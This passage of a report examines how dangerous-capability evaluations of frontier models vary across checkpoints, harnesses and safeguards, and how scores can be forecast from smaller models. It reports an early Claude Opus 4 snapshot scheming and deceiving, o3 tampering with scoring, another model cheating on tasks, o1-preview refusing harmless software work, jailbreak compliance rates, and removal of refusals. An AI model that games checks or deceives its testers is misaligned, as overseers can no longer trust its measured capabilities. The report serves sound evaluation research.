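| Answers questions about people correctly | 55% | 47% |

OpenAI reports nine tests of whether o1 follows the right instruction when several conflict or when someone tries to trick it. Its scores rose on seven and fell by one point on the other two. These tests measure whose instructions the model follows, not skill at a long hacking task, but the results fit OpenAI's account that later versions of o1 followed instructions better.

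The later version scored 8 points lower on questions about people, but its rate of invented answers also fell, from 20 to 16 percent, possibly because it declined to answer more often when its confidence was low. If so, it may have had as much knowledge as before, in which case the later score would understate that knowledge.

OpenAI may also have changed the tests between the two reports. o1's results on a multilingual knowledge test match those from December to three decimal places in every language, so OpenAI seems to have reused some old scores despite the general note. An unchanged score in the April report is therefore weak evidence that the model hadn't changed.

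### Deep research and the released o3

Deep research is a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes long reports. It originally ran on an early version of o3, which OpenAI had trained further for browsing. OpenAI published its test results in February 2025 and released o3 itself in April. In both cases it used over a hundred public hacking exercises, ran each 16 times, and calculated the success rate for 12 attempts. The following scores are for models without web access:

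| Hacking exercises | Deep research, on an early o3 | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| High-school level | 82% | 89% |
| Collegiate level | 55% | 68% |
| Professional level | 47% | 59% |

The released o3 scored 7 to 13 points higher at every level. OpenAI attributed its advantage over earlier models to better use of tools and of long attempts, both of which can improve late in training.

The two were much closer on SWE-bench Verified, where deep research scored 68 percent and the best o3 variant, a helpful-only model, scored 71 percent on the same 477 tasks.

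The largest gap is in biology. OpenAI rewrote 108 multiple-choice questions about faulty laboratory protocols so that the model had to explain the fix in its own words. Nineteen scientists with doctorates answered the same questions, and their median score was 42 percent. The best deep research variant scored 28 percent in February. Two months later, in OpenAI's tests before the April launch of o3, the helpful-only version with web access scored at least as high as the scientists' median. A tester who had only the February result would still have concluded that the model was well below a typical expert at this kind of troubleshooting.

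Part of this gap may come from how OpenAI tested the models. The questions derive from a published dataset, so a model with web access could have found discussions of them. Browsing changed deep research's score by only 1 point, which suggests that this was not a serious problem in February, but o3 may have been better at finding such material. The 42 percent also comes from a variant without refusals, while the best deep research score comes from the safety-trained version. Refusals probably do not explain the gap, however, because deep research without safety training scored no higher than 28 percent.

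Deep research is also an imperfect stand-in for an early checkpoint of o3. It branched off from the main line of training, and some of its own training went to learning to search, which didn't help in hacking tests without web access. That may have lowered its scores by a few points. If so, the table overstates how much ordinary training improved o3 between February and April.

Despite these gains, OpenAI found that neither model reached its High threshold in cybersecurity, though it revised its policy between the two launches. Its models were closer to the threshold in biology. OpenAI had already written in February that they were "on the cusp" of being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which would cross the High threshold. A gain of 14 points on a relevant test would therefore be a reason to repeat the whole assessment.

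### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI's simulated network attack, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps. In April 2026 AISI reported that a checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all of them in 3 of 10 runs. In May it reported that a newer checkpoint had done so in 6 of 10.

A success rate that doubles in a month looks like rapid progress, but ten runs per checkpoint can't establish it. Fisher's exact test gives a way to check. It starts from the assumption that both checkpoints are equally likely to succeed, and takes as given that 9 of the 20 runs succeeded in total. It then asks how often chance alone would divide those nine successes at least as unevenly as 3 and 6. The probability of exactly 3 successes for the older checkpoint is

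C(10,3) × C(10,6) / C(20,9) = 120 × 210 / 167,960 ≈ 0.15

where C(*n*,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. Adding the cases with 0, 1 and 2 successes gives 0.185. Doubling that, to include equally uneven results in the other direction, gives a two-sided *p* of about 0.37. In other words, two equally capable checkpoints would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time.

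The older checkpoint succeeded 3 times, so the newer one would have needed 9 successes out of 10 for the difference to meet the usual standard of statistical significance (*p* below 0.05). If the true success rates were 30 and 60 percent, AISI would need between 40 and 50 runs of each checkpoint to have about an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That would be expensive because each run uses so many tokens.

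The newer checkpoint may still be far better than the older one, or slightly worse. Taken separately, the results are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7 to 65 percent for the older checkpoint and from 26 to 88 percent for the newer one. A test this small would often miss a large improvement, so the lack of a statistically significant difference does little to rule out a dangerous capability.

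The comparison also depends on AISI having given both checkpoints the same software and token budget, because a larger token budget in May could have produced the three extra completions without any change to the model.

### An early Claude Opus 4 that misbehaved

An early checkpoint can also look more dangerous than the released model. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to release it. Anthropic attributed much of this behavior to the snapshot's tendency to follow harmful instructions in its system prompt, and said further training had since reduced the problem.

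Apollo's finding was about behaviour, meaning what the model tends to do in a given situation. Developers use the last stages of training to change behaviour, and they can change it a great deal quickly. A released model that deceives people less often than its early snapshot may be just as able to deceive them. The finding is therefore little evidence of how far capability scores move between checkpoints, but it suggests that results from an early checkpoint go out of date faster for behaviour than for capability.

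### How large the gaps are beside measurement error

Testers can get very different scores from the same model by changing how they test it. OpenAI reports that o3-mini scored 39 percent on SWE-bench Verified with the Agentless harness and 61 percent with OpenAI's internal tools, at the same reasoning effort. This 22-point difference is about three times the 7-point gap between the near-final o1's score and the later score.

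Web access had an even larger effect on deep research's hacking scores, raising its success rate on the collegiate exercises from 55 to 91 percent. OpenAI reviewed the attempts and found many in which the model had come across a published solution or a crucial hint. After OpenAI excluded those attempts, the difference between the single-attempt success rates with and without browsing was within the margin of error.

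METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, varied widely with the scoring method. In some runs the model cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the task. In June 2026, METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11 hours if those runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The estimates differ by a factor of about 25, although both come from the same weights and the same attempts.

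Cheating is a particular problem for comparisons between checkpoints because training can change how often a model cheats. OpenAI saw o1-preview exploit flaws in its hacking exercises but did not see o1 do so. When METR tested early checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini, o3 tried to cheat in roughly 1 percent of all attempts. In one task, which required making a program run faster, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts. METR scored those attempts as zero. If a later checkpoint had cheated more often, that rule could have lowered its score even if it had become more capable.

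Differences between checkpoints can matter even when they are smaller than the measurement error. If testers use the same harness, tools and scoring for both checkpoints, many of the errors affect both scores in the same way and largely cancel out. OpenAI used the same harness for both o1 scores, so the 22-point harness effect for o3-mini is no reason to dismiss the 7-point gain for o1. But if testers change the setup along with the checkpoint, they can't tell which one changed the score.

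The errors do not cancel when testers compare a single score with a capability threshold. For o3-mini, a better harness alone reduced *e*, the shortfall in elicitation, by 22 points, while in most of the published pairs *g*, the gain from further training, was 14 points or less. A developer with a near-final checkpoint and a weak harness might therefore reduce its uncertainty more by improving the harness than by repeating the same test on the final weights.

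The margins of error that developers publish cover only a small part of this variation. OpenAI calculates its 95 percent confidence intervals by resampling a model's attempts at a fixed set of problems. As OpenAI acknowledges, this method captures random variation between attempts but not the effect of which problems were chosen, and the intervals can be too narrow when the set is small. They also don't account for how the model's score would change with a different harness.

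### How these comparisons became public

None of these comparisons comes from a study designed to measure how much checkpoints differ. The o1 case became known because people questioned published scores that looked wrong. The o3 comparison exists because OpenAI built a product on an early version of the model. AISI happened to test Claude Mythos Preview twice, and the early Opus 4 snapshot attracted attention because Apollo's advice was alarming. The comparisons cover four models from two developers, and only o1 and o3 were compared on more than one test.

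Published comparisons between checkpoints and released models may overstate the typical gap, because people have little reason to write about a checkpoint that scored within a point of the released model. They could also understate it, because developers decide which results to publish and have little incentive to draw attention to a large jump just before launch.

Developers almost certainly have better data. OpenAI says it ran Preparedness evaluations throughout o1's development, "including a final sweep before model launch". For o3 and o4-mini, it ran automated tests on intermediate checkpoints and again on the launch candidates. Scores from the same tests at each point would show how quickly each capability was changing near the end of training. OpenAI's o1 report gives Preparedness results only for the near-final checkpoint.

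## Can smaller or less trained models predict what the final one can do?

A developer who runs the same test on several models, each trained with more computing power than the last, can extend the trend to forecast the score of a model that nobody has trained yet. This forecast estimates *g*, the gain in ability from the proxy to the final checkpoint, which testers would otherwise have to guess. Researchers can forecast quite accurately how well a model will predict text, but they have had much less success forecasting which tasks it will be able to do.

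### From computing power to test scores

Developers track a model's loss during base training. Loss is perplexity on a different scale, so a lower loss means better predictions of text. Loss falls smoothly as compute rises, and researchers call a formula for this relationship a scaling law. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give a common version:

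*L* = *h* + *c* / *C*^γ

*C* is the training compute, *L* is the loss, and *h* is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used. The developer finds *h*, *c* and γ by fitting the formula to small training runs. If γ is 0.05, for example, every tenfold increase in compute removes about 11 percent of the loss above *h*.

A lower loss does not reveal which tasks the model can do, so forecasting a test score takes a second formula. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, give one that links loss to accuracy:

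*y* = *a* × exp(*kx*) + *b*

Here *y* is the score, *x* is how badly the model predicts a chosen body of text, and *a*, *k* and *b* are again constants that the forecaster fits to existing models.

Forecasters can also skip the loss and relate the score directly to compute. A straight line won't do, because it would eventually pass 100 percent, but the log-odds of success often do rise in a roughly straight line:

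ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α + β log₁₀ *C*

where *p* is the success rate. Turned back into percentages, the line becomes an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at first, fastest around 50 percent, and slowly again near the top.

Suppose that three models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before, score 2, 5 and 12 percent on a test. Their log-odds are −3.89, −2.94 and −1.99. Each step adds about 0.95, so the points are nearly on a straight line, and one more step gives −1.04, or 26 percent. The forecast depends on the slope:

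| Slope per tenfold step | One more step | Two more steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 21% | 33% |
| 0.95 | 26% | 48% |
| 1.25 | 32% | 62% |

An error of 0.3 in the slope is easy to make. If the test has 100 tasks, a score of 2 percent is two successes, and chance alone produces a standard error of about 0.4 in the slope. The developer would need roughly 170 tasks to reduce the standard error to 0.3.

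A forecast can also be wrong because it assumes the wrong curve. The three scores also grow by a factor of about 2.4 at each step, and if that growth continued, the next model would score 29 percent and the one after it 72 percent. The two curves fit the known scores about equally well, but their predictions for the later model differ by 24 points.

These errors hardly matter over a short distance. If a near-final checkpoint scores 12 percent and the remaining training multiplies its effective compute by 1.26 (a tenth of a step), the forecast is 13 percent. A slope error of 0.3 changes that forecast by less than half a percentage point. A near-final checkpoint is therefore a much better starting point than a small model, provided that the remaining training resembles the training so far.

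### Why test scores are harder to predict than loss

One of OpenAI's goals in building GPT-4 was a training system "that scales predictably", according to its 2023 report on the model, quoted in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's scores on programming problems from much smaller training runs. Such forecasts can be highly accurate if existing models already do better than chance on the task, according to *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), which cites the GPT-4 report as part of its evidence.

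*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites another success, in which researchers predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from runs that used a thousandth of the compute. It also cites a failure: small models can help a developer choose training data for a large one, but the choice may no longer be valid if the developer changes other training settings.

Schaeffer and colleagues studied five families of open models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks to find where performance becomes hard to predict. They followed each question through the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a score. On ARC Challenge, a benchmark of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation with training compute above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions. That share fell to about 40 percent when the researchers rescaled the probabilities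 to cover only the listed options, and it fell further when they marked each answer right or wrong.

Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers. Suppose a larger model gives the correct option a probability of 20 percent, up from 10, but gives one wrong option 25 percent, up from 5. It now gets the question wrong, even though its probability for the correct answer has doubled. To forecast the score, a researcher has to predict the probability of every option.

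This particular problem doesn't arise when a model writes an exploit or a laboratory protocol, because open-ended tasks have no list of options. But the broader finding is that each further calculation between the model's probabilities and the final score weakens the score's link to compute, which suggests that performance on open-ended tasks may be hard to predict. A hacking exercise, for example, involves thousands of predicted words, several tool calls and a single pass or fail at the end.

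Lourie and colleagues checked how often the link between loss and accuracy holds. They reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18, or 39 percent. On the other 28, larger models did worse, scores rose and then fell, results were noisy or showed no trend, or performance jumped suddenly.

Small changes in method could also change the trend. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, scores rose and fell as models grew in one study but followed a clean scaling law in another. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. The choice of text for measuring loss could even reverse which of two training datasets seemed to produce better models.

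These results come from small research models and may understate how well a developer could forecast if it kept the data, software and question format fixed. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better techniques could make such forecasts reliable. Average scores are also easier to predict than scores on individual tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues cite research in which the trends became clearer once the scores covered dozens of benchmarks. But such an average is a poor predictor of any particular dangerous skill.

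### Abilities that appear suddenly

The log-odds method fails if every existing model scores zero, because the log-odds of zero are minus infinity. It also fails on a multiple-choice test if every model scores at chance. Researchers call an ability emergent if models show no sign of it below a certain scale and improve quickly above it. An emergent dangerous ability would be especially hard to predict from smaller models.

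Snell and colleagues tried to forecast when such an ability would appear. They fine-tuned small models on the task itself and found that these models began to improve at a higher loss, in other words with less base training, than models that had only seen a few examples in their prompt. The more fine-tuning examples they used, the earlier the improvement began. They described this with the formula

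*E* = *k* × (log *D*)^α + *c*

where *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples and *E* is the loss at which improvement begins. They then followed the curve down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. This gave the point at which an ordinary model, without fine-tuning, should start to succeed.

They tested the method on four standard benchmarks, including school mathematics and general knowledge. Larger open models had already begun to succeed on all four, so the researchers could check their forecasts. Their best estimates were within 0.1 nats (a unit of loss) of the point where the ability actually appeared. In some cases, the method worked with models trained with only a quarter of the compute needed to reach that point.

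A factor of four is a short range, only about 0.6 orders of magnitude. The method also needs training data, and the most useful fine-tuning sets often had a few hundred examples. A developer could collect that many virology questions but would struggle to collect that many network attacks that each take an expert many hours. The finding still supports fine-tuning proxy models on dangerous tasks, because this can reveal an ability that will later appear without special training.

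Snell and colleagues took most of their data from checkpoints saved during single training runs. They found that models of different sizes performed similarly when they had the same loss, even after fine-tuning. A developer could therefore use checkpoints from the current run to forecast what the final model can do, instead of training a series of small models.

Some jumps in ability may look sudden only because researchers have tested too few models. Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to results from 47 weaker models and tested the predictions on 30 stronger ones. On four tasks that others had called emergent, such as unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers, performance followed a steep but smooth S-shaped curve. The forecasts were often accurate even when the weaker models did only slightly better than chance. The team also published its formulas before checking them on 20 newer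 models, with good results.

### Forecasts from earlier checkpoints

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, found a way to measure a model's progress on a task before it can solve it. They show the model an expert's solution and record how well it predicts each word. For instance, they count how often the expert's next word is among the model's five most likely choices. A model that can't produce the solution may still rate the right steps as likely, so this measure can improve while the test score stays at zero.

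The researchers applied the method to the published checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They fitted curves to checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps and predicted the scores at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as much compute. Across ten multiple-choice benchmarks, the typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts based on loss and 5.5 for those based on compute.

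The new measure gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks. On one of the others, it missed by 6.9 points while the forecast from compute was almost exact. All the results come from one model, and Patel and colleagues did not test the method on agent tasks. A good score on those tasks would be harder to interpret, because a model that follows an expert's transcript never has to recover from its own mistakes.

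The evidence is weaker for post-training, the only training a near-final checkpoint has left. Patel and colleagues extrapolated their measure to nearly twice the post-training compute, with an average error of about 4 percent of the measure's range. They did not forecast test scores at this stage, although the measure and the scores were strongly correlated.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) forecast test scores during reinforcement learning by fitting curves to the first 200 steps of two training runs on a Qwen3 model. It then continued both runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The run on mathematics alone kept improving at about the same rate for each doubling of compute. The run on mathematics and programming levelled off, so its straight-line forecast became increasingly too high. Both kinds of curve had fitted the first 200 steps, so it was impossible to tell from the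 early data which run would slow down.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) explains why this prediction is difficult. Performance during reinforcement learning tends to follow an S-shaped curve with a ceiling, but researchers can't reliably estimate the ceiling from a run that stops before the curve levels off. Early on, a run that will stall at 40 percent can look much like one that will reach 90 percent. However, the study found that loss after base training predicts performance after a lot of reinforcement learning fairly well, and better than it predicts performance just before reinforcement learning begins.

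A tester can also give the earlier checkpoint many attempts at each problem. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) measured the share of problems that base checkpoints solved at least once in several attempts, before and after reinforcement learning. Checkpoints that scored higher before reinforcement learning generally scored higher after it. If an early checkpoint occasionally completes a dangerous task, testers should therefore expect the model to complete it more reliably after later training. Repeated failure is less informative, because in some experiments reinforcement learning increased the share of problems that the model solved within 32 attempts.

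Predicting which problems a model will learn to solve is much harder. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) tested whether one post-trained version of a base model could predict the gains of another. For one base model, the two versions' gains on individual problems had a correlation of 0.37, compared with 0.28 for the best signal from the base model alone. For a second base model, the figures were 0.28 and 0.16. Testing a predecessor built on the same base is therefore useful, but even a correlation of 0.37 explains only about 14 percent of the variation between problems.

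### Forecasting what agents can do

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., February 2025) predicts the scores of the best available models on three agent benchmarks. It bases its forecasts on release dates because most developers no longer publish how much compute they use. The forecasts therefore describe the progress of the whole industry and can't show what one developer's next checkpoint will do.

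They first compared six methods on 38 existing models, each time fitting the method to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. Predicting scores directly from release dates gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. The error was smaller when they first predicted general ability and then used it to predict the score. It was 8.2 points when they measured general ability with a set of benchmarks, and 9.5 points when they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. They chose the Chatbot Arena method because its ratings were available for nearly all leading models.

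Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for a simple harness and for the best published results:

| Benchmark | January 2026, simple harness | January 2026, best published results | Expected date of a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
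| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; experts score 1) | 0.73 | no forecast | 1 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates in brackets are 95 percent intervals. The SWE-bench Verified and Cybench forecasts assume the best software, while the RE-Bench forecast uses results from METR, which had put little effort into elicitation.

The large gap between the two SWE-bench forecasts comes from the harness, the software used to run the model on the tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of the tasks with the researchers' simple harness and 62 percent with the best public one. If a forecaster fits a curve to poorly elicited scores, the forecast will include the shortfall in elicitation, *e*.

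By April 2025, nine months before the forecast date, OpenAI's best o3 variant had scored 71 percent, above the 54 percent in Pimpale and colleagues' lower forecast. This shows that a developer with good tools could exceed the lower forecast. It does not show that the forecasting method was wrong, because OpenAI probably used better software than the simple harness Pimpale and colleagues used.

Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low because they fitted them almost entirely to models from before the o-series. Epoch's central estimate is that reasoning training has the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute, which would be a whole step in the invented example, from 12 percent to 26 percent. Pimpale and colleagues also limited each run to 2 million tokens, and AISI's hacking results suggest that newer models can do much more with more tokens.

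### Cheap tests in place of costly ones

A developer can also predict the result of a resource-intensive test by running a less intensive one on the final checkpoint. This avoids having to estimate *g*, because the developer is testing the checkpoint it will release. Researchers also call the less intensive test a proxy, but unlike a proxy model, it stands in for another test.

*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) built such a test from existing benchmarks. It used 14 recent models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, with known scores on four agent benchmarks. For each agent benchmark, it selected the 100 questions from 19 cheaper benchmarks that best predicted the models' scores. It repeated the selection 14 times, leaving out a different model each time, and predicted the missing model's score.

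PACE's predictions were off by 3.8 percentage points on average, and it correctly picked the better of two models about 84 percent of the time. It cost less than 1 percent as much as the full agent tests. The researchers estimate that running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified costs $1.19 per task, or about $600 for all 500 tasks. A developer could afford to use PACE on every checkpoint, as Song and colleagues suggest, though their study used 14 separate models rather than successive checkpoints of one.

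A small average error can be misleading if the models all have similar scores. If 14 models are within a few points of each other, predicting their average score for every model would give a small error. PACE had its smallest error on SWE-bench Verified, 2.1 points, but also its weakest correlation with the true ranking.

The questions selected by PACE are another reason for caution. Of the 100 used to predict scores on SWE-bench Verified, 65 tested image understanding, although that benchmark involves only text and code. Song and colleagues explain that nearly all the models could already handle the direct coding questions, so visual puzzles better distinguished strong models from weak ones. This works as long as the skills improve together. If a developer spent the last month of training on hacking exercises, the model could get much better at hacking without improving at visual puzzles,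 and PACE would miss the change. Song and colleagues acknowledge that prediction errors may be larger for models unlike the ones they used.

Ruan and colleagues found that a single measure of general ability accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation in standard benchmark scores across 77 base models. Using a few such measures, they estimated how benchmark scores relate to performance on agent tasks in weaker chat models. They then used GPT-4's benchmark scores to predict how it would do on those tasks. The predictions were accurate, and programming ability was especially important. But the method needs benchmark scores from the stronger model, so a developer can use it only once some version of that model exists.

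### Applying forecasts to dangerous capabilities

Most of the studies above forecast performance on short questions with known answers. The abilities that worry developers most involve long tasks, on which small forecasting errors compound. If a task has 20 independent steps and a model is forecast to complete each one 95 percent of the time, its forecast chance of completing the task is 36 percent. The actual chance is 23 percent if the true reliability per step is 93 percent, and 54 percent if it is 97 percent. Even a two-point error, which would be excellent for any of the methods described here, leaves the developer unsure whether the model will usually fail or usually succeed. Forecasting each step separately is still better than forecasting only complete successes, because small models will complete some steps, and developers can measure how often.

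Data are also scarce for the tests closest to real harm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes forecasting uplift, the extra success that people have with a model's help, as a weighted sum of the model's scores on public benchmarks. It proposes this because human trials can take months and new models arrive much faster. The weights would have to come from earlier trials, and estimating five weights takes at least five trials, preferably many more. The two biology trials that CSIS described would be too few, and they measured different things. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* also notes that different dangers would need different formulas, because the benchmarks that predict biological uplift may not predict skill at hacking.

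A central forecast alone is not enough to rule out a capability. In the invented example, the central forecast of 26 percent is below the 30 percent threshold, but a slope error of 0.3 puts the model above it. Pimpale and colleagues' method had a typical error of 9.5 points on ordinary benchmarks. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, one forecast in 20 will be at least 16 points too low. A developer who accepts that risk could rule out only scores above 42 percent. Even this margin may be too small, because Pimpale and colleagues tested some of their forecasts over just two months.

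A forecast from smaller models therefore can't rule out a dangerous capability in a large one. It can still help a developer decide which tests and safeguards to prepare, which is partly why developers do small trial runs before a large one. If the forecast is near or above the threshold, the developer can recruit experts and strengthen security before the model is finished. Policies that require new tests after a set increase in compute also rely on a link between compute and ability, but only to decide when to test again.

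Forecasts of what the released model can do are more trustworthy when they are based on a near-final checkpoint, especially if the developer has run the same test with the same harness on several earlier checkpoints. The developer can then see how fast the score has been rising and set the safety margin accordingly. This works only while the training stays the same. If the developer adds a new kind of task or tool, it has to test the affected skills again.

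## Should testers use the released model or one without refusals?

Testing the final checkpoint leaves no doubt about whether later training changed the model's capabilities, but the result can still understate them because a refusal normally counts as a failure.

Suppose a model would solve a share *a* of the tasks if it tried them all, and it refuses a share *r*. If the refused tasks are as hard as the rest, its score is

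*S* = *a* × (1 − *r*)

A model that could solve 60 percent of the tasks but refuses 30 percent of them scores 42 percent if the refused tasks are as hard as the rest. The missing 18 points are part of *e*, the shortfall in elicitation. A tester who knows the refusal rate could divide 42 by 0.7 to recover the 60, but models tend to refuse the tasks that look most dangerous, and those may be harder or easier than the others. Without assuming equal difficulty, the tester knows only that the true figure is between 42 percent (if the model would have failed every task it refused) and 72 percent (if it would have solved them all). If the threshold were 50 percent, the tester could not tell whether the model had reached it.

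Refusals sometimes leave testers without a score. In one of OpenAI's tests of o1, people chose the more persuasive of two short political messages. The helpful-only o1 won 47.1 percent of its comparisons with GPT-4o, while the safety-trained version refused the task. Refusals also affect tasks that look harmless. The safety-trained o1-preview often refused to rebuild OpenAI's programming interface, which lowered its results on some software tasks.

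Experts in nuclear and radiological weapons held 42 conversations with a helpful-only version of o1, and OpenAI's final ratings were medium risk for 10 of them and low for the rest. The safety-trained version refused every prompt rated medium or above, so OpenAI gave it a low rating in this area. That rating depends on the refusals, which can be much weaker against people trying to defeat them than against direct requests. In *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) found that the smaller of their two models complied with 1.3 percent of direct harmful requests but 31.5 percent of jailbreaks written by people.

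### Results with and without refusals

Helpful-only models remove this error but can introduce another. OpenAI tested the near-final o1 and the older o1-preview in both forms:

| Test | Model | Safety-trained | Helpful-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving a published virus sequence from a public database | o1 | 83% | 83% |
| The same retrieval task | o1-preview | 100% | 0% |
| BioLP-Bench (errors in laboratory protocols) | o1 | 33–34% | 33–34% |
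| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | o1-preview | 41.3% | 41.3% |
| MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions, 10 attempts) | o1 | 24% | 27% |
| MakeMePay (talking another model into a payment) | o1 | 27% | 24% |

Most of the pairs have nearly identical scores. The gap on MLE-bench is about two competitions out of 75. On MakeMePay, each variant had 1,000 conversations, and two equally persuasive variants would differ by 3 points or more by chance about one time in eight. But safety training clearly reduced the payments that o1-preview and o1-mini obtained.

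The o1-preview result on the retrieval task is harder to dismiss as chance. OpenAI describes the figures as success rates over 10 runs, although 83 percent looks more like five successes in six. Even with only six runs each, if two variants were equally capable, one would succeed every time and the other fail every time in fewer than one in 400 comparisons. So the helpful-only variant was worse at this task, at least with the software OpenAI used. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but it says that its helpful-only models "have different post-training procedures" from the launched ones. A variant that handles its tools slightly differently could fail a task with several steps every time.

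*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* defines a model without safeguards as one that should be about as capable as the released version, or more capable, on topics where neither refuses. The helpful-only o1-preview did not meet that definition on this task. A developer who tested only that variant would have concluded that o1-preview could not do something the released model did every time.

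Testers have to account for how a helpful-only model was trained, as well as for its lack of refusals. They can run both it and the released model on harmless tasks that need the same skills as the dangerous ones. If the helpful-only model does worse on the harmless tasks, its low score on the dangerous ones is weak evidence that the released model lacks the capability. When both models have a score on the dangerous tasks, a developer who wants to rule out a capability should use the higher one.

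It might seem simpler to go back to a checkpoint from before the model learned to refuse. Xu and colleagues published scores for each stage of post-training, which show what such a checkpoint would miss. They measured refusals with a set of mostly benign requests and dangerous knowledge with WMDP, the multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons and hacking:

| Apertus 1.5 | After training on example answers | After reinforcement learning | Released model |
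|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters: requests refused | 3.6% | 7.6% | 81.5% |
| Dangerous knowledge | 51.7% | 50.7% | 53.4% |
| Use of tools | 32.2% | 39.8% | 48.2% |
| 70 billion parameters: requests refused | 2.9% | 24.7% | 67.6% |
| Dangerous knowledge | 54.6% | 56.1% | 56.9% |
| Use of tools | 43.3% | 43.5% | 56.0% |

Both models came to refuse most of the requests, and their scores for dangerous knowledge went up slightly. Most of the refusals appeared in the last part of post-training, when the team trained the models on preferences between answers. The same training made them better at using tools, by about 8 points for the smaller model and 12 for the larger one. The checkpoint from just before that training would have refused much less, but a tester who used it for hacking exercises would have tested a model noticeably worse at using tools.

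Testers can remove the refusals from the release candidate, so the modified copy has all the training that the released model has. Removing the refusals can damage the copy, though.

### How the gap grows with model size

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measures what happens when someone removes the refusals of open models. It comes from the same team at the research organisation FAR.AI as the earlier paper *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. It defines the safety gap as the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them, and covers Llama-3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion.

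They estimated dangerous capability by multiplying the model's accuracy on WMDP by its compliance, the share of openly harmful requests that it answered. WMDP's questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. The estimate is again the product *a* × (1 − *r*), except that the two factors come from different sets of questions.

Removing the refusals hardly changed accuracy. On the biology questions, it ranged from about 55 percent for the smallest Llama model to about 85 percent for the largest, with or without safeguards. But most of the original models answered fewer than 5 percent of the harmful requests, while the modified copies answered up to 95 percent.

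Suppose compliance rises from 5 to 95 percent at both ends of the Llama range. The estimates would then be:

| Llama-3 model | Accuracy | With refusals | Without refusals | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 55% | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 405 billion parameters | 85% | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

A developer who tested only the released versions, which refuse harmful requests, would find the models almost equally harmless despite a 400-fold difference in size. Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in both model families, although one 70-billion-parameter Llama model complied with far more harmful requests than the other Llama models even before it was modified.

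The accuracy figures understate the growth in knowledge. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25 percent. If a model guesses at random on every question it can't answer, a score of 55 percent means it can answer about 40 percent of the questions without guessing, and a score of 85 percent means it can answer about 80 percent. By that measure, the largest model has twice as much knowledge as the smallest.

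On the other hand, multiplying the two results assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous requests as on harmless multiple-choice questions. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is too high if the model is less accurate on dangerous requests. Answering a multiple-choice question is much easier than giving someone instructions that work. The estimate is more useful for comparing a model with and without refusals than for deciding whether either version has crossed a capability threshold.

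The study also shows how a modified copy can mislead a tester. Retrained copies scored lower on written answers to 100 harmless trivia questions, typically by 10 to 30 percentage points, though larger models lost less. A method that needed no retraining had almost no effect on answer quality. The damage did not show in the multiple-choice scores, because a model can still pick the right letter when its written answers have become worse. A tester who checked a damaged copy only with WMDP would think it was fine, and might then attribute its poor red-teaming results to a lack of knowledge.

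### The case for testing both

Testing a helpful-only model shows what the trained weights can do, and testing the released model shows how much of that a user can get. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* argues that developers should publish both results, because each affects how to interpret the other. If the helpful-only model has no dangerous capabilities, weak refusals are more a warning about the next model than a reason to withhold this one. If it does have dangerous capabilities, strong refusals may make the model safe to offer as a hosted service, but not safe to release with its weights. If its refusals are weak, the developer needs better safeguards before any kind of release.

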